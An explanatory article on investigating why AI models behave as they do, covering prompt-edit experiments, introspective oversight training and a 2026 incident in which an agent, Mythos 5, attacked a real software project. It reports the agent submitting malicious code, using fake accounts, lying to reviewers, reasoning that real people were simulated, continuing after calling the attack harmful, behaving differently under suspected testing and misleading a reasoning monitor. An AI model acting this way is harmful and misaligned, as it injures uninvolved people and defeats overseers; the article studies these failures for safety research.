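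Most users would rather ask "why?" than propose an edit. Training the models to answer this question worked less well. After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the user's opinion as a cause of its verdict in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82% of cases where it hadn't. The larger model separated the two kinds of case better, at 61% and 31%. On the CHIVE cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

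A model that predicts its own behavior well may not be introspecting. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the same data about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. The same held with the roles reversed. Each model seems to have learned the other's tendencies from the data, without access to its internals.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) reports the opposite. It describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with a separate "observer" role, trained to answer questions about what the model does in its usual role. In tests of whether the model had lied, cheated or given in to pressure, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer's access to its own internals helped. But another outside model, without this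 training, scored 0.828 just by reading the conversations. The training may therefore have suited the two larger models badly, so it remains unclear whether access to internals explains the observer's advantage.

### What an edit can and cannot show

Editing a prompt can show that a detail affects a model's behavior without anyone having to trust the model's own account or interpret its activations. A bank that used a language model to assess loan files could change only the applicant's postcode, collect 30 recommendations for each version of the file and compare them. With a simple credit model, one run of each version would be enough.

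The test would measure how often the model refuses, but the applicant received only one recommendation. If the model refuses her in 60% of runs with one postcode and 10% with another, the postcode matters, but she could have been refused with either. Small differences in rates may also be due to chance. When the true rate is 50%, a rate measured from 30 answers is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so Karvonen and colleagues required a change of at least 50 points before calling a claim true.

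Changing only one thing is also difficult. Moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of the list put another show first. A new postcode may no longer match the street address in the loan file, and the model might react to the mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check for edits that changed more than one factor, and this removed about a tenth of the claims that had passed the other filters. The checker may still have missed some of these edits.

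Some behavior is too unstable to explain by editing the prompt. A minor edit, such as changing a comma, can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. The edit has an effect, but knowing that would not help anyone predict the next name.

An edit that doesn't change the output is weaker evidence than one that does. At the lenient bank, removing the guarantor made no difference only because the applicant also had a steady income. Similarly, if a loan file reveals an applicant's neighborhood in two places, removing one mention may have no effect even though the model relies on the neighborhood. To detect that reliance, the tester would have to think of removing both.

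The investigating agent can test only the causes it thinks of, and the screening step skips behavior that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers. Reading a model's internals might suggest causes that nobody would otherwise consider, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They took four odd behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained using their autoencoder, and described only the behaviors to two older Claude models. For every behavior, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. However, people had already found all of these causes, so the experiment can't show how many remain undiscovered.

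## An AI agent that attacked a real software project

Collecting 30 answers to an edited prompt is easy and harmless, because nobody has to act on them. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work on a task, sometimes for hundreds of steps, and its actions can affect other people. In July 2026, an agent attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the agent's task, and investigators had to work out why.

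The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it did 122 runs across seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

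In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then used fake accounts to push for approval from the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, Mythos 5 called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

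### Why a long run is harder to explain than an answer

Chance plays a part at every step, and small chances add up, so a cause can be almost undetectable at any single step and still make a large difference to the whole run. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of turning to an outside target at any given step. An investigator who reruns one step 30 times will probably never see it happen, but over 200 steps it happens in about 63% of runs. Halving the chance at each step would lower that to about 39%.

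A long run also produces more text than a model can read at once, so the model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Mythos 5's summary called the real people it had found "personas", and its later steps started from this misleading description.

The agent's actions also change its surroundings. Investigators can't return a real maintainer to the moment before a message arrived, so they can rerun such steps only in a simulation. One run can affect another. UK AISI found that an agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and that later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

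The attack has several possible explanations. In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. But agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the internet to deceive people, and their training affected how they responded to these conditions.

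These causes interact, like the two signals at the strict bank. The attack required internet access, but five of the seven models had the same access and took none of the 19 actions.

### Replaying the run with something changed

To separate some of these causes, AISI researchers restarted the run from a recorded point. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the procedure:

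1. Take the summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
2. Edit the summary, for example by adding that the maintainer is a real person.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another language model invents realistic results for its tools. Nothing reaches the internet.
4. Have a language model judge whether the agent continued the attack.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the rates.

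This is the same comparison as in the prompt-editing experiments, except that the output is a series of actions. The researchers separately asked the model direct questions about the same edited summary, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

The researchers wrote 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the project had come up only because of a keyword match, and that the people involved were outside the authorized targets. They used between 0 and 16 clarifications at a time, in steps of two, and ran each number 25 times, for a total of 225 runs per model. They chose the clarifications at random, so the results show the effect of more evidence rather than of any particular sentence.

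Even the version with no clarifications differed from the original summary, because the researchers had replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. The experiment therefore shows that Mythos 5 could continue the attack without the original wording, but not how much that wording contributed to the attack.

### It said the attack was harmful and attacked anyway

The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued in every one of the 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not every run reached the final stage.)

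But the clarifications did change its answers. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. An investigator who relied on these answers would have predicted that it would stop.

The researchers then added a section to the summary with the heading "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This was by far the most effective edit. With 25 runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but that is well below the rate without the section. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model continued at all, though they note that such limits would normally be in the user's instructions rather than in a summary.

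One of the 16 clarifications had already excluded the maintainer from the authorized targets, so a direct order seems to have mattered more than the facts behind it. But the new section was also more prominent and included an instruction to undo earlier actions against the maintainer. Someone would have to test these differences separately to know which one stopped the attack.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

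### Arguments that all led to the same conclusion

Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. If this caused the attack, the explanation would be simple and fairly reassuring, since the model would have been mistaken about what was real. The researchers therefore examined the arguments it gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. The table gives four of them.

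| Mythos 5's reason for calling the maintainer simulated | Share of its answers | Why the reason is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use one |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the project was the solution |
| The project fits the theme of the exercise | 21% | Mythos 5 had searched for projects that fit the theme |
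| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because that conclusion would make it acceptable to continue the task. But the maintainer was real, so arguments for the false conclusion were more likely to be invalid even without such a motive. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems.

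Better evidence comes from how Mythos 5's reasoning changed during the attack. It became more likely to call the maintainer simulated, even though the new information was mostly evidence against this. Claude Opus 5, which judged the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, evidence for a link in one, and no clear evidence in the other six. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

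The replays also suggest that the claim that the situation was a simulation did not drive the attack. When clarifications made Mythos 5 more likely to say that the maintainer was a real person, it attacked just as often. As with the planted hints, the written reasons were a poor guide to what would change the result. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any reasoning about real-world harm.

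### Where Anthropic's explanation differs

Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the attack about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The later attack strayed somewhat less from the task, because the model had first tried permitted methods.

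Anthropic had already learned from the earlier incident not to rely on a model's stated reasons. In July the company said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. Its replays had shown the same pattern that AISI later found. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had no meaningful effect on its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case the model stopped.

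Similar attacks can also have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 continued much less often. Another model, used only for internal research, stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real. But when Anthropic replayed the run, the model continued attacking in most of the replays, so the original recording alone would have given far too favourable an impression of its judgment.

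AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models attack less often but disagree about why. AISI tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios that resembled the incident to find out how common the behavior was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. For the cases where a model didn't try, it also shows the main explanation for stopping found in the model's reasoning.

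| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
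| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't be confident of this, because these models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Their caution seems justified, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same low attack rate.

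AISI suspects that the biased reasoning came from training that rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but it had no access to the details of that training. Anthropic did have access, and in its September investigation it found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning. These examples did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. It did find that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

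Replays change what the model reads but not its weights, so they can't settle this question. To test a cause in training, someone would have to train the model again without it.

### Which step was the decisive one

The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. AISI restarted the run from a point where Mythos 5 was already working against the maintainer. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when a model recognized the harm early, but almost never stopped once they began. The clarifications might therefore have helped if Mythos 5 had read them before it chose a target.

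Having a computer read the record and find the step where things went wrong would be useful, especially when several agents work together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Their benchmark, Who and When, contains records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked which agent made the decisive error and at which step. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

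Later methods do better by estimating what a correction would have changed. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a language model propose a correction and predict how the run would have continued. Their method found the right step in 47.5% of failures from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built systems. Both studies predate the current models, which may well do better.

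Predicting the effect of a correction is still weaker evidence than replaying the run with it, and even the human labels are judgments about what would have happened. Some failures may have no decisive step. If correcting one step only delays the attack until the agent finds another route, the cause is whatever kept pushing it towards such routes. When an agent uses an account left behind by an earlier run, the record of its own run may not contain the most important step.

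### What the maintainer can learn

Investigators can explain to the maintainer reasonably well why Mythos 5 chose their project. It had searched for projects that matched the theme of its exercise, and this one did. The maintainer had done nothing to invite the attack except run a public project that accepted suggestions. The replays suggest that, by the time Mythos 5 was ready to submit the code, clearer signs that the maintainer was a real person would not have stopped it. A direct order not to attack probably would have, and cutting off internet access certainly would have.

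The maintainer can't check most of this independently. AISI worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to notify the users involved, but only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is to conduct an independent review. Even with full access, nobody could say exactly why this run went as it did, because replays and prompt edits only measure how often a behaviour occurs. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs, and chance may partly explain why this one was different.

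The investigations are less useful for predicting the next incident. AISI tested only cybersecurity tasks and does not know how far its findings apply elsewhere. Simulated replays may also be less informative with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's behavioral tests of Mythos 5.2, researchers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior.

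A monitor can stop an attack without fully explaining it, but only if the model's own account doesn't mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier Mythos 5 incident. One that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.
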